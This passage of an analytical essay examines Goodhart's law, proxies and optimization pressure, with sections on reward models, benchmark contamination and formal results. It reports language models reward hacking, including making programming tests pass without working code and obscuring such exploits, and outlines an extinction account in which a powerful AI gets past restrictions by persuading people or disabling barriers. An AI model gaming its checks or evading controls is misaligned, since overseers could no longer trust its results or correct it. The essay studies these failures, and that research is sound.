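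The nail count is therefore safe for one decision and unsafe for another, so measures can't simply be sorted into proxies and non-proxies. According to Wentworth, an unsafe measure doesn't have to do harm immediately. If the factory has been making useless giant nails, switching to a smaller mould improves both the number and the size. Trade-offs begin once managers have made every improvement that doesn't make something else worse, and Wentworth expects most real organizations to have reached that point already. Still, a factory with a culture of needless perfectionism might gain at first from pressure to make more nails.

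The test has limits that the essay doesn't discuss. It shows whether anything bypasses the measure, but not whether more of the measure is always better. A factory can make more nails than anyone will buy, for example. The test also applies to the nails themselves, but a manager usually sees a report about them. That report isn't on any path to the goal, and a foreman can change it without changing the nails.

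Davies reads the law more narrowly, as a claim about proxies for "internal states of complex systems" that nobody can observe directly. On this reading, the law doesn't apply to the number of smallpox infections. In a later post, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, Davies exempts outputs and inputs in general, and adds that Goodhart can hardly have opposed targets as such, since he advised on the 1989 law behind New Zealand's inflation target.

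A reader of the later post objected that officials can count only the smallpox infections that people detect or report. Officials could lower the figure by testing less or by threatening anyone who reports a case. Davies had already acknowledged that direct measures can be inaccurate, but regarded this as a separate problem from Goodhart's law. The two problems seem connected, however, if the figure becomes less accurate *because* officials are under pressure to lower it. In that case the target has increased the discrepancy, just as bonuses do when they lead researchers to split one result into three papers. The reader suggested using measures that are hard to influence except in the intended way. A central bank, for example, should not compile the inflation statistics by which the public judges it.

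The table applies the three definitions to four targets. A target is "covered" if it is the kind of measure the law is about, and "exempt" if it isn't.

| Target, and the goal behind it | Neth: features left out or misweighted | Wentworth: paths that bypass the measure | Davies: hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of nails, for valuable nails | Covered, because it ignores size and strength | Exempt for buying machines, covered for choosing moulds | Apparently exempt, because anyone can inspect a nail |
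| Reported cases, for ending smallpox | Covered, because reports are only correlated with infections | Covered if officials can discourage reports | Exempt |
| Inflation, for stable prices and steady output | Covered, because it ignores output | Covered, because interest rates also affect output | Exempt |
| Tests passed, for a program that works | Covered, because it ignores whatever the tests don't check | Covered, because code can pass without working | Unclear |

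Neth's definition covers all four targets, and Davies's covers one at most. Even the nail factory, a common illustration of Goodhart's law, seems to fall outside Davies's version of it, because the managers chose a bad target but nothing about the nails was hidden from them.

The row for inflation depends on the goal in the first column. If a government cared only about stable prices, inflation would be exempt on every definition, apart from the question of which prices to count. But King describes central banks as bringing inflation back to target gradually after a rise in costs, because doing it faster would cause needless swings in output. They forgo lower inflation when it would disrupt output too much, much as the department head turned down ten bad papers. This suggests that they care about output too. Inflation is then a proxy in Neth's sense, and Carney and Sumner disagreed about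 whether it succeeded.

A defender of the law can reasonably choose any of these definitions, but can't use Davies's to dismiss inflation targets as a counterexample and then switch to Neth's to count the nail factory as an example of the law.

### Rewards that a computer can check

The last row of the table matters in AI because developers now train language models partly on tests of this kind. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earned a high reward more likely. The reward often comes from a second model trained to predict how people would rate an answer. For mathematics and programming, a simple rule can instead set the reward based on whether the answer matches a known solution or the code passes a set of tests.

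In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a model called R1-Zero with rules like these. It avoided learned reward models because it had found that, in large-scale training, they might be open to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers intended. DeepSeek still used learned reward models to train the related model R1 on more general requests, which no rule could check.

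Rule-based rewards can also be exploited. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that a model in training had learned to make programming tests pass without writing code that performed the required task. Neth cites another 2025 paper, by Chen and colleagues, on language models that exploit their rewards in coding and problem solving and obscure this.

The tests were only ever a proxy for working software, and programmers knew this long before the exploits. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A set of tests tries a program on a limited number of inputs, while its users care about all the others as well. Calling the tests a proxy after the exploits may look like the circular reply in reverse, where a measure is called a proxy only once it has failed, but anyone applying Neth's definition could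 have called them a proxy before the first model was trained.

DeepSeek also made a comparison when it explained why it preferred rules, saying that learned reward models are easier to exploit. Finding that models can exploit tests doesn't contradict that. It would contradict the claim that a checkable reward is the goal itself. The common term "verifiable rewards" may encourage that belief, but the computer verifies only that the tests passed.

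In mathematics, whether a target is a proxy depends on what the developer wants. If she wants the right answer to a particular problem, a rule that compares the model's answer with the right one checks the goal itself. If she wants a model that reasons well, a right answer is only a sign of good reasoning, since the model may have guessed or made two errors that cancel out. She can decide which she wants before training starts.

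Models trained with rule-based rewards became much better at mathematics and programming. A defender of Goodhart's law who calls tests proxies when a model exploits them must also call them proxies while the model was learning to program, and so must accept this improvement as evidence against the law.

### Discounting a high score

Sceptics about AI also use the word "proxy" to dismiss rising scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that artificial general intelligence, a machine with the general intelligence of a human being, is mathematically impossible. Rising benchmark scores seem to count against this claim. They reply, citing Goodhart's law, that once developers optimize for a benchmark, its scores are a weaker guide to the ability it was meant to detect.

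They support this with SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems on which the best reported scores were near 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting its results in February 2026, after finding that models from several developers could reproduce some of the published solutions from memory, which made the models look better than they were. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that made models look worse by rejecting correct solutions. Anyone who discounts the successes because the benchmark was faulty therefore has to discount some of the failures too.

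Landgrebe and Smith rightly concede that a compromised benchmark can't establish that a system has an ability, but doesn't show that the system lacks it either. Suppose, for example, that someone thinks a system is equally likely to have or lack general intelligence. She expects a system with it to pass a certain test nine times in ten, and a system without it three times in ten. If the system passes, her probability that it has general intelligence should rise from 50% to 75%. If she then learns that the answers were in the training data, she may decide that a system without general intelligence would have passed eight times in ten, and her probability should drop to about 53%. The leaked answers make the pass much weaker evidence of general intelligence, but they don't make it evidence against it.

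Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on tests that are continuously renewed, use material held out of training, and resist optimization. An examiner can confirm in advance that a test is new and that its material is held out. But Landgrebe and Smith are also confident that nobody can design an evaluation that detects reliable performance without becoming a target itself, so on their view an examiner couldn't confirm in advance that a test resists optimization. If a machine passed, they could say that the test wasn't resistant.

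Without that condition, the prediction could be refuted, and some of Landgrebe and Smith's own evidence counts against it. They cite SWE-bench Pro, whose makers used non-public code to limit this problem. Leading models solved about 23% of it when it came out in 2025, compared with over 70% of the older benchmark. They acknowledge that part of the gap exists because the new problems were longer and harder. But 23% is much more than one would expect from systems that could not cope with material absent from their training.

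Neth defends sceptics against the charge of moving the goalposts. On his view, benchmarks such as chess, or the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, were always proxies for intelligence rather than definitions of it. When a system passes one without being generally intelligent, we learn what the benchmark left out and should replace it with a better one.

This is a reasonable way to treat a proxy. A sceptic who replaces a benchmark changes the measure but keeps the goal fixed. The "not a proxy" reply is abused when a defender changes the goal to match the measure, for example by deciding after a success that publishing was good research all along.

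Neth's defence works, however, only if we can tell that the system passed without general intelligence. This was easy with chess, because anyone could check that a chess program could do nothing else. But if a sceptic's only evidence that a system lacks general intelligence is that a machine shouldn't have it, the reasoning is circular, and no benchmark could ever count as evidence of general intelligence in a machine.

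A sceptic who moves the goalposts should also lose some confidence. If they said that only a generally intelligent machine could pass a test, and then decide that a machine that passed isn't intelligent, they were wrong about what the test required. One such mistake is forgivable, but after several, the sceptic has less reason to trust the next test, including when a machine fails it.

### What the reply costs

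A defender can honestly reply that a working target is "not a proxy" if they fix the meaning of "proxy" in advance, but they have to give something up. Under a narrow definition such as Davies's, successful inflation targets aren't counterexamples to the law, but missed ones, and probably nail factories, no longer support it. A wide definition such as Neth's keeps all that evidence, but makes almost every target that works a counterexample to the law's universal wording.

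The difference can be large. Suppose someone has records of 100 targets, of which 50 failed. If she looks through the 50 successes and dismisses 40 as not really proxies, 60 targets remain, of which 50, or 83%, failed. If she instead writes down a definition first, it might exclude the same 40 successes but also 30 of the failures. Then 30 targets remain, of which 20, or 67%, failed.

A department head deciding whether to pay for papers can check today whether the definition covers publication counts. If it does, she can use the 67%. The 83% doesn't help her, because to know whether it applied to her count, she would already have to know whether the count would fail.

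## Has a target that works just not been optimized hard enough?

A department head might agree in advance that her publication count is a proxy, and research might still be improving after five years of bonuses. A defender of Goodhart's law can still reply that the count wasn't optimized hard enough because the bonuses were too small.

The answer that a target hasn't been optimized hard enough can be correct. A furnace just hot enough to melt iron won't melt tungsten, but tungsten does melt, at about 3,400°C. Chemists can state the temperature needed, though, while people who defend Goodhart's law this way rarely say how much optimization would be enough.

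### Why no success refutes the claim

The reply usually relies on the limit claim that every imperfect proxy fails at some amount of pressure, where failing means that the goal falls below its peak. The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins, in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957), called claims of this form "all-and-some" statements. One of his examples is the claim that every substance has a solvent. A chemist can confirm the claim for one substance by dissolving it, but can't refute it by trying a thousand liquids without success, because the next one might work. Similarly, a proxy that still works doesn't refute the limit claim, because it might fail under more pressure.

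Watkins compared such claims to the belief that a house is haunted. Rustling in the night is some evidence of a ghost, but silence doesn't count against one, because the ghost may have been quiet. He thought such one-sided evidence gives no real support. Counted this way, a record of 60 failed targets and 40 successful ones gives the claim 60 confirmations and no counterexamples, and a record of one failure and 99 successes still gives it one confirmation and no counterexamples. A long list of failures may be good evidence that targets *often* fail, but that is a different claim, and the successes count against it.

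He did not dismiss all-and-some statements as meaningless, and he thought people could test them once someone narrowed down the "some". For example, no number of failed attempts can refute the belief that a disease has a cure, but three years of hard work without a cure would refute the belief that researchers can find one in that time.

But evidence can refute some all-and-some statements, either alone or in combination with another hypothesis, as Hempel (1958) replied to Watkins in *Empirical Statements And Falsifiability*. Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, gives an example from economics. Economists often assume that for every consumer there is some function that represents her preferences by giving a higher number to whatever she likes better. They don't specify the function, so the claim looks as hard to refute as the one about solvents. But a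 consumer who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea refutes it, because no function could assign numbers that fit all three choices.

The equivalent for Goodhart's law would be a case that rules out any greater optimization pressure. The department that hired the best of its twelve applicants by choosing the most published was such a case, but in most successes someone could have optimized the target harder.

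### Weak, uniform and quantitative versions

Kovarik and colleagues call their claim about human extinction "weak" because it concerns only what happens in the limit. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, a series of posts that overlaps with their paper, distinguishes this weak version from a uniform and a quantitative one. All three are about extinction, but the same distinctions apply to ordinary proxy failure. In the table, M is an imperfect proxy, G is the goal, p is an amount of pressure, and F(M, p) means that M fails at p. ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

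| Version | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | ∀M ∃p F(M, p) | Every imperfect proxy has its own amount of pressure at which it fails |
| Uniform | ∃p ∀M F(M, p) | There is one amount of pressure at which every imperfect proxy fails |
| Quantitative | p* = f(M, G) | The turning point p* depends on the proxy and the goal in a stated way |

The order of the symbols matters. Everybody has a mother, but it doesn't follow that somebody is everybody's mother. If there were only three proxies, and they failed from 3, 5 and 50 nats onwards, 50 nats would be enough to make all of them fail, so the weak version would imply the uniform one. But if people can always devise a proxy that takes more optimization to break than the last, the weak version may be true even though the uniform one is false.

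The uniform version is a stronger claim but no easier to refute. If a proxy still works at 50 nats, the amount that defeats every proxy may be 60. The claim becomes testable only when someone specifies that amount. If every imperfect proxy is supposed to fail by 20 nats, one that still works at 20 nats refutes the claim.

The weak version could be true even if AI posed no danger of extinction. Kovarik and colleagues meant it as a cautious claim that sceptics about AI risk could accept, since the amount of optimization it requires may be impossible to reach in practice. Even if it is reachable, developers might give AI systems goals that don't call for unlimited optimization. They might also stop when things start to get worse, improve the goal, and continue. Kovarik and colleagues doubt that repeated correction fully solves the problem. A system continually trained on human feedback is in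 effect maximizing human approval over the long run, and approval can also be a proxy.

Their wording also covers only "virtually any" goal. It has to allow exceptions, because an AI system whose only goal is to shut down immediately would presumably harm nobody. They say that they left the claim loose. But someone who decided which goals were exceptions only after seeing which ones did no harm could dismiss every counterexample, either by calling the goal an exception or by saying it hadn't been optimized hard enough.

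### Putting a number on pressure

Hiring from the top tenth of applicants counts as 2.3 nats because you would get such an applicant only one time in ten if you picked at random. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed a general scale of this kind in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), based on the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or one in four, are at least that good, which gives 2 bits (about 1.4 nats). To measure the pressure on a proxy, you rank the outcomes by the proxy.

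AI researchers often use a related figure, the KL divergence, for best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers to the same question and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They usually calculate the divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from giving every possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1 according to its proxy score. A random answer is equally likely to have any rank, so the probability density of its rank is 1 throughout. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of its rank is nuⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of the ratio between these densities is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and the KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the answers the program keeps. For those answers, ln u averages −1/n, and substituting this gives the formula.

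| Answers sampled (n) | Pressure by the formula |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 nats |
| 16 | 1.84 nats |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 nats |

Taking the best of 16 random answers optimizes a little less hard than accepting only answers from the top sixteenth, because the best of 16 falls outside the top sixteenth about 36% of the time. Accepting only the top sixteenth would be ln 16, or 2.77 nats, of optimization.

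Pressure rises slowly with effort on this scale. Going from a thousand answers to a million takes a thousand times as much sampling and adds only 6.9 nats. A defender who says that a proxy would fail under best-of-n sampling at 50 nats may be right, but reaching 50 nats would take about 14 billion trillion answers to each question, and nobody is going to sample that many.

The formula can also overstate the pressure. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it gives only an upper limit on the divergence. The formula is accurate when the model has so many possible answers that it rarely gives the same one twice. In their example, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Sampling can at most raise the probability of the better answer from a half to one, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or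 0.69 nats, even when the formula gives 12.82.

This correction can help either side. If someone reports that a proxy held up under 12.82 nats of optimization, and the true figure was 0.69, a defender of Goodhart's law can fairly say that the test was much weaker than reported. But the defender can't add that the proxy would have failed at 5 nats, because no amount of sampling from that model could apply 5 nats.

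If the law comes with a scale, a proxy's success can count against it without refuting it. Suppose a defender claims that a proxy's turning point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20 nats. A listener gives this claim a 50% probability, and the alternative is that the proxy never fails. If the proxy still works at 10 nats, the listener's probability for the claim should fall to 33%. If the range had been 0 to 1,000 nats, it should fall only to 49.7%. Watkins made a similar point about mermaids. If there is a mermaid somewhere in a region and you can search a random tenth of it, you have a one in ten chance of seeing her. If the region grows but the area you can search doesn't, that chance shrinks towards zero, and so does the significance of not seeing her.

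A quantitative version of Goodhart's law can be tested on more than a single number. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied language models optimized against a learned reward model, and used a second, larger reward model to stand in for the goal. For best-of-n sampling, the paper proposes that the goal changes by d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants estimated from the data. On this curve, the goal peaks when d is α/(2β) and returns to its starting value when d is α/β. Because d doubles between those points, the KL divergence quadruples. If the goal peaks at 3 nats, it should therefore fall below its starting value beyond 12 nats.

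They chose this curve using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, or about 6 nats, and only then ran one with up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. If the new results had strayed far from the curve, they couldn't have explained away the mismatch by saying the optimization pressure was still too low.

### Schools, firms and training runs

These scales are hard to apply outside such experiments. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski distinguishes two kinds of optimization. A selection process tries many options, evaluates each, and keeps the best. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows only one path, and each turn affects which turns are possible later. Demski says measuring optimization is "fairly objective" for selection, because one can compare the chosen option with a random one, but "very subjective" for control, because it depends on a judgement about what would otherwise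 have happened.

A department that hires from a pile of applications is selecting. The publication lists already exist, so anyone can count how many are at least as long as the winner's. Paying bonuses to existing staff is closer to control, because the staff change what they write, and this year's work affects what they can write next year. Suppose the department reaches 80 papers. To express this in nats, the head has to decide how often a department without bonuses would have published that many. The answer might be one in a thousand (6.9 nats) if she compares her department with small colleges, or one in three (1.1 nats) if she compares it with large laboratories.

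The measures reviewed in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* rely on a default of this kind, and the paper ends without a satisfactory one. Yudkowsky conceded that for most real problems nobody can calculate the exact figure. This gives the "not hard enough" reply a second way to escape refutation, because a defender who can choose the comparison after seeing the result can make the optimization pressure behind almost any success look small.

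Rarity also differs from what people usually mean when they say a school is under pressure, which is that jobs or money depend on its test scores. A teacher who alters pupils' answers after an exam can produce one-in-a-million results in an afternoon, while a good teacher may need years to reach the top tenth. On Yudkowsky's scale, the teacher who cheated has optimized far harder, even if both stood to gain the same bonus. Some measures also fail under hardly any pressure. If pupils take a test seriously only because nothing depends on it, attaching even a small reward could spoil it as a measure.

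In training a language model, researchers can at least calculate a divergence, measured in nats, by comparing the model's answers before and after. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning took far more nats than best-of-n sampling, both to improve performance on the goal and to damage it. Without a penalty on divergence, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas in best-of-n sampling it grows with the logarithm of n. Some of the divergence may have nothing to do with the proxy. A model that picked up British spelling during training would diverge from the original model even if spelling affected neither the proxy nor the goal. But a small, well-aimed change could alter the model's behaviour a great deal while adding very few nats.

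Gao and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use KL divergence to compare different optimization methods. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling looked more alike when they measured pressure by how much the proxy's score had risen, although some differences remained. A proxy that survives 10 nats of reinforcement learning may therefore have had an easier test than one that survives 10 nats of best-of-n sampling. A defender of Goodhart's law can legitimately raise this objection, and the next experiment could settle it.

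### What can be said for the reply

Science has many claims about limits. Mongin's standard example of an all-and-some statement is "For every metal there is a melting point", and nobody considers its form a defect. People reasonably believe it even of a metal that nobody has melted, because they understand what heat does to metals. The claim that every proxy fails if optimized hard enough can likewise rest on an account of why proxies should fail, and critics can attack that account even if no proxy's success refutes the claim itself.

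Kovarik and colleagues set out such an account for extinction, without endorsing it. On this account, people can't specify perfectly what they value, and a sufficiently powerful AI system with an imperfect goal has a reason to take apart almost anything for resources, including things people need to live. Any restrictions on it will by default fail, because it can persuade people to help, build other machines, disable the barriers, or do something nobody foresaw. A critic can dispute any of these steps, for example by arguing that some restrictions would hold. But the account assumes an optimizer of unlimited power, so it doesn't help predict how a bonus will affect a university department.

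Defenders can also point out that pressure tends to grow. A company that samples 16 answers today may sample 1,000 in a few years, which by the formula takes it from 1.84 nats to 5.91. Staff gradually learn what a bonus scheme rewards, so the same bonus may distort their work more in its tenth year than in its second. This is a good reason not to make too much of an early success. It also implies that targets should do worse with age even when the rewards stay the same, which can be tested.

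A warning can be right even if nobody knows where the turning point is. If a child keeps blowing into a balloon, you can tell her it will burst without knowing which breath will do it, because you know a child can blow hard enough to burst a balloon. A car tyre would also burst if she blew hard enough, but she can't, so there would be no reason to stop her.

Every beam breaks under enough load, but an engineer deciding whether a floor will hold a piano needs to know how much load. She can find out because people have loaded beams until they broke and worked out how strength depends on material and shape. A rectangular beam twice as deep, for instance, carries about four times as much. For most proxies, nobody has a comparable way to predict how much optimization they can take before they fail. Gao and colleagues made a start by finding that α and β varied smoothly with the size of the reward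 model, but that result covers only proxies of that kind.

Engineers can safely load a sample beam until it breaks. Kovarik and colleagues observe that nobody should test by experiment whether AI would cause human extinction unless they are already confident that it wouldn't. Simple simulations may not help much either. In a boat-racing game that Kovarik and colleagues mention, the worst possible outcome is a crash, so a proxy that works well in the game is no evidence about extinction. Defenders of the extinction claim therefore can't be expected to produce a complete test, but the lack of one isn't evidence for the claim. People who make claims about publication counts should still be expected to test them, because they can do so safely.

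### Making the reply fair

A defender can fairly reply "not hard enough" if they first specify a scale and a range for the turning point, and agree to admit they were wrong if the target still works beyond that range.

Pressure can be measured in units other than nats. Before the head introduces her scheme, a defender could propose to measure it by the share of each promotion decision that depends on publications, with five years at each level and outside experts to judge the research. They might predict that research will improve when the share is a tenth and begin to decline somewhere between a quarter and a half. Because they predicted the improvement at a tenth, they can say the pressure was too low if it happens, but they can't say this if research is still improving at a half. The scale would be useless for comparing the department with an AI company, but it is good enough to test this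 prediction.

After a miss, the defender may have a good reason to move the range up. Perhaps an audit caught people who were padding their lists. The defender could then predict an earlier decline in departments without audits. But they should count the first prediction as a failure, and if they keep moving the range without predicting anything else, others should lose confidence in the claim. A share of a promotion cannot exceed 100%, so on that scale the defender can't keep moving the range up indefinitely. A scale in nats has no such limit unless the number of options is finite.

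Sceptics can make a matching excuse, that every useful proxy works if people push it gently enough. No failure refutes this, because less pressure is always conceivable. If research declines when publications decide half of each promotion, the sceptic can say the head should have stopped at a quarter, and if it declines at a quarter, at a tenth. To make the claim testable, the sceptic also has to give a number. If the sceptic predicts that research will still be improving at a half, and the defender predicts that it will have begun to decline by then, a trial at a half can prove one of them wrong.

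## Do the mathematical versions of the law allow a proxy to succeed?

A trial could settle what happens in one department, but several researchers have tried to prove what must happen to any proxy that meets certain conditions. They usually present their results as versions of Goodhart's law, but the proxy succeeds in many of these results.

### Choosing the highest score

The simplest version uses the equation M = G + discrepancy. Suppose the quality of applicants' research (G) and the discrepancy each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The two are independent, so you can't use an applicant's quality to predict how much her publication count overstates or understates it. The head of department hires the applicant with the highest M.

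With 10 applicants, the winner's M averages 2.18. Goal and discrepancy vary equally, so each contributes half of this on average, and the winner's research is about 1.09 standard deviations better than a typical applicant's. That advantage rises to 1.77 with 100 applicants and 2.29 with 1,000. On average, the count makes the winner's advantage look twice as large as it is, so with 1,000 applicants it appears to be 4.58. Even so, a larger pool always gives the head a better researcher on average.

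If goal and discrepancy vary by different amounts, the goal's share of the winner's M is ρ², where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. A correlation of 0.9 gives a share of 81%, and a correlation of 0.3 gives 9%. Even at 9%, the goal's contribution grows as M grows. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) describes such a proxy as inefficient but not doomed.

### Rare errors and heavy tails

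This result depends on large errors being very rare. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values at least four standard deviations above average are at least five above. A very high count is therefore more likely to come from both high talent and good luck than from extreme luck alone.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common. Wealth is an example, since some people are thousands of times as rich as the average person. Height doesn't have a heavy tail, and nobody is ten times as tall as average. If the discrepancy has a heavy tail and the goal doesn't, a very high count almost always comes from one enormous error.

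Suppose a database counts papers correctly for 999 applicants in 1,000 but credits the other one with a random number of extra papers, up to a million. The table compares this count with the noisy count above. It shows the winner's average research quality, in standard deviations above a typical applicant's.

| Applicants | Moderate noise for everyone | Rare, enormous errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
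| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

A pool of 100 probably contains no errors, so the head hires the best researcher. A pool of 10,000 almost certainly contains several, so the head hires the applicant with the largest error, who is on average no better than a typical applicant. The turning point comes between 100 and 200 applicants.

The goal falls below its peak here, but not below its starting level. Thomas and Kwa point out that it can't fall below that level if the goal and the discrepancy are independent. An applicant with better research needs less luck to reach a given publication count. So if luck is independent of research quality, reaching that count is never a sign of worse research, and hiring by publication count at worst wastes effort.

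In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyzed several other distributions. They asked whether a higher M still goes with a higher G among candidates who pass a cut-off on M. In what they call the weak form of the law, the correlation within this group falls to about zero, so further selection is useless. In the strong form, the correlation turns negative and further selection does harm.

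The strong form can arise when the goal has an upper limit and the discrepancy follows a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which the average size of errors above a threshold is proportional to that threshold. Suppose errors of at least x average 1.5x, and the cut-off is 100 papers. Applicants whose research is worth nothing need an error of at least 100 to pass, so the counts of those who pass average 150. Applicants whose research is worth 10 papers need an error of at least 90, so the errors of those who pass average 135 and their counts average 145. Among those who pass, the better researchers therefore tend to have lower counts.

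El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this case to derive a rule of thumb for how selective you can safely be. By their figures, you can pick the top 49% if the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, and the top 14% if it is 0.99. To pick the top 1%, you would need a correlation of 0.99995.

The rule doesn't carry over to other kinds of error, so a correlation is a poor guide to how hard you can optimize unless you also know what the tails look like. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula for the case where goal and discrepancy are both normal, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 stays informative until about the top one in 50 billion. The noisy count in the first column has a correlation of 0.71, for which the rule would allow no selection, yet hiring the best of 1,000 gains the head 2.29 standard deviations. When goal and discrepancy both followed power laws, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the harm began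 only around the top one in 4 million, whereas the rule would have put it near one in 256.

There may be more than one turning point. When the discrepancy was log-normal, which is heavy-tailed, their calculations showed the goal rising, falling, and then rising again above its first peak. They warn that the numbers may be unreliable. If the numbers are right, a sceptic could also use the "not hard enough" reply and say that a failed proxy would have recovered under more pressure.

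Limiting the pressure in nats doesn't remove the danger of heavy tails either. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that when proxy scores have a heavy tail, a language model can achieve as high an average score as you like with as little divergence as you like. Suppose one answer in 10 million gets a mistaken score of a million points. A model that learns to give that answer once in 100,000 times raises its average score by about 10 points while diverging by only about 0.00004 nats, even if its other answers don't improve. But they also proved that when the errors are light-tailed and independent and the goal has no upper limit, the goal rises without limit as developers relax the penalty on divergence.

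### Errors that depend on the goal

Assuming independence makes the mathematics easier, but Kwa and colleagues concede that the assumption seems not to hold in practice. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* called it implausible. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but a world full of lifelike smiling dummies would have many more smiles and no more happiness. The reviewer didn't expect such errors to behave like random noise.

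Without independence, the goal can end far below its starting level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet strict enough selection makes the goal infinitely bad, because the discrepancy has the heaviest tail among the worst options. This is roughly like a department where the weakest researchers are the most likely to have wildly inflated counts, perhaps because they spend their time inflating them.

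They also simulated a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how much it shapes its users' tastes. Across 100,000 possible settings, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. But the setting that scored highest on the proxy scored 986 on the goal, while the best available score was 56,539. They don't regard the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems.

Dependence can do harm even when it makes the proxy more accurate. In an example from the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the discrepancy starts out normal and independent, and stricter selection keeps improving the goal. Now make the count exact for everyone whose research is more than one standard deviation from average, and leave it noisy for the rest. Only middling applicants can now get lucky, so they fill the top of the list. The winner's research levels off at about one standard deviation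 above average, however large the pool. (The example's author guessed that it would fall back to zero, but the better of the middling applicants still need less luck than the others.)

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop independence in two cases. In the first, goal and discrepancy are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, which is positive if they tend to rise together. When the cut-off m is high, the average goal of those who pass is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). They assume the goal varies more than the discrepancy, which makes the multiplier of m positive, so the average goal rises without limit as m does.

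The term a + c in the formula is the covariance between the proxy and the goal. So, more generally, the goal in this model keeps rising whenever the proxy was positively correlated with it to begin with.

In their other case, the goal cannot go below zero, and the discrepancy has a heavy tail and tends to be largest when the goal is smallest. Selection then drives the goal towards zero, and does so faster when the tail is lighter, meaning that its exponent is larger. In the limit, doubling the cut-off divides the average goal by four if the exponent is 3, and by eight if it is 4. The way errors depend on the goal can therefore matter as much as how large they get.

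### Should a success carry the law's name?

Majka and El-Mhamdi call their first case the "benign Goodhart's law". As the cut-off gets stricter, the goal approaches its maximum, but the correlation between proxy and goal among those who pass approaches zero, because the people left have similar proxy values. Height is presumably a poor guide to who scores the most points in a professional basketball league, where nearly everyone is tall, but a team that ignored height when choosing players would still do worse.

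Broader still is the "regressional" variant, Manheim and Garrabrant's name for selecting luck along with talent, which happens with every imperfect correlation. Something further has to go wrong in their other three variants:

- In the extremal variant, the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in a gale that exceeds its design limits.
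- In the causal variant, acting on the relationship breaks it, as when someone builds so many windmills that they slow the wind.
- In the adversarial variant, somebody with different aims exploits the proxy.

Other names vary from paper to paper, even when the papers share an author.

| What happens to the goal | When | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | Goal and discrepancy are both normal, and the proxy starts with a positive correlation | "Very weak" (El-Mhamdi and Hoang), "benign" (Majka and El-Mhamdi) |
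| Rises, then returns to its starting level | The discrepancy is independent and has a much heavier tail than the goal | "Strong" (El-Mhamdi and Hoang), "weak" (Majka and El-Mhamdi), "catastrophic" (Kwa and colleagues) |
| Falls towards its lowest possible level | The discrepancy has its heaviest tail, or its largest values, where the goal is worst | "Infinite" (El-Mhamdi and Hoang), "strong" (Majka and El-Mhamdi) |

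One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that ending up where you started is hardly a catastrophe, and that an AI company might take the result as permission to proceed at full speed. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", a standard term for a model losing one skill while learning another.

There is a good case for naming the mild effects too. Suppose the head has to outbid other departments for the best of 1,000 applicants, and the price is equivalent to 3 standard deviations of research. If she takes the score of 4.58 at face value, she thinks she has gained 1.58, but she has lost 0.71. She has hired an excellent researcher but overpaid. Had she known about the regressional variant, she would have halved the score to 2.29. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* makes a similar distinction, treating the regressional effect as unavoidable with a fixed,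 imperfect metric but the mistakes of over-optimization as avoidable. This distinction would be hard to state clearly if both went by one name.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that any definition that includes it is very broad. If 100 departments reward publications, and research improves in 90 and declines in 10, the regressional variant holds in all 100 because every publication count is an imperfect proxy. A defender could then count all 100 departments as confirmations of Goodhart's law, even though the proxy succeeded in 90 of them. This would be a third way of protecting the law, and a more powerful one than the "not a proxy" and "not hard enough" replies, because it counts a success as support, while they only dismiss it.

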